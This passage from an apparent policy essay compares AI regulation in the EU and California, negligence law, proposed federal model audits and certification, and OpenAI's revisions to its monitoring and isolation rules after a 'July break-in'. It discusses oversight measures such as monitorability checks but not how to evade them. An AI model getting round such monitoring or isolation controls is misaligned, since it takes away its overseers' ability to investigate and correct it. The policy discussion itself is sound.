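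The penalties also differ greatly. A company with a yearly turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million in the EU, compared with at most $1 million for one violation in California.

Courts can also act, but only after somebody has suffered harm and can show what caused it. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges assess negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what an industry usually does. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugs did without one. A developer sued over an omitted risk might therefore gain little by showing that its rivals had omitted it too.

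Some people want advanced models checked before release. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) accused the company of changing its models in ways that would make incidents like the July break-in harder to investigate. He called for mandatory independent audits, such as those in his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before releasing them, which would bring the United States closer to licensing. Kierans and colleagues propose certification by a federal body, with limits on liability as an incentive to take part. The Price-Anderson Act is a warning about such limits, because it capped what reactor owners had to pay without reducing the damage an accident could do.

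### Rules for a fast-moving field

Developers answer that formal rules would go out of date too quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", starting with safeguards people can agree on now and strengthening them as models improve. METR found that developers' safety policies similarly allow for updates as the companies learn more about the risks.

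The argument is right about timing. A developer that had reviewed its risks in December 2016 on a ten-year cycle would be due for its next review now, and its current list would predate the publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even a five-year-old list would predate ChatGPT.

OpenAI's record only partly supports the argument. The company changed its monitoring and isolation rules within weeks of the July break-in, which might have taken a regulator years. Over the same period it did not change its list of Tracked Categories, which was almost 20 months old by early December 2026. A company that can revise its list quickly may still leave it unchanged, and it can remove a risk as easily as add one.

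An American reactor owner may alter its plant without NRC approval unless the change meets one of several criteria, for example that it would more than minimally increase the frequency of a known accident or could cause a new type of accident. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer add safeguards or risk categories immediately but require an outside body's agreement before it dropped one. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have responded to the break-in as fast as it did, but it would have needed outside agreement to remove persuasion as a category.

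Competition is another obstacle, because a company that accepts such a rule alone may lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI now wants developers to share some rules. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open what the threshold for this check should be and how a developer would meet it.
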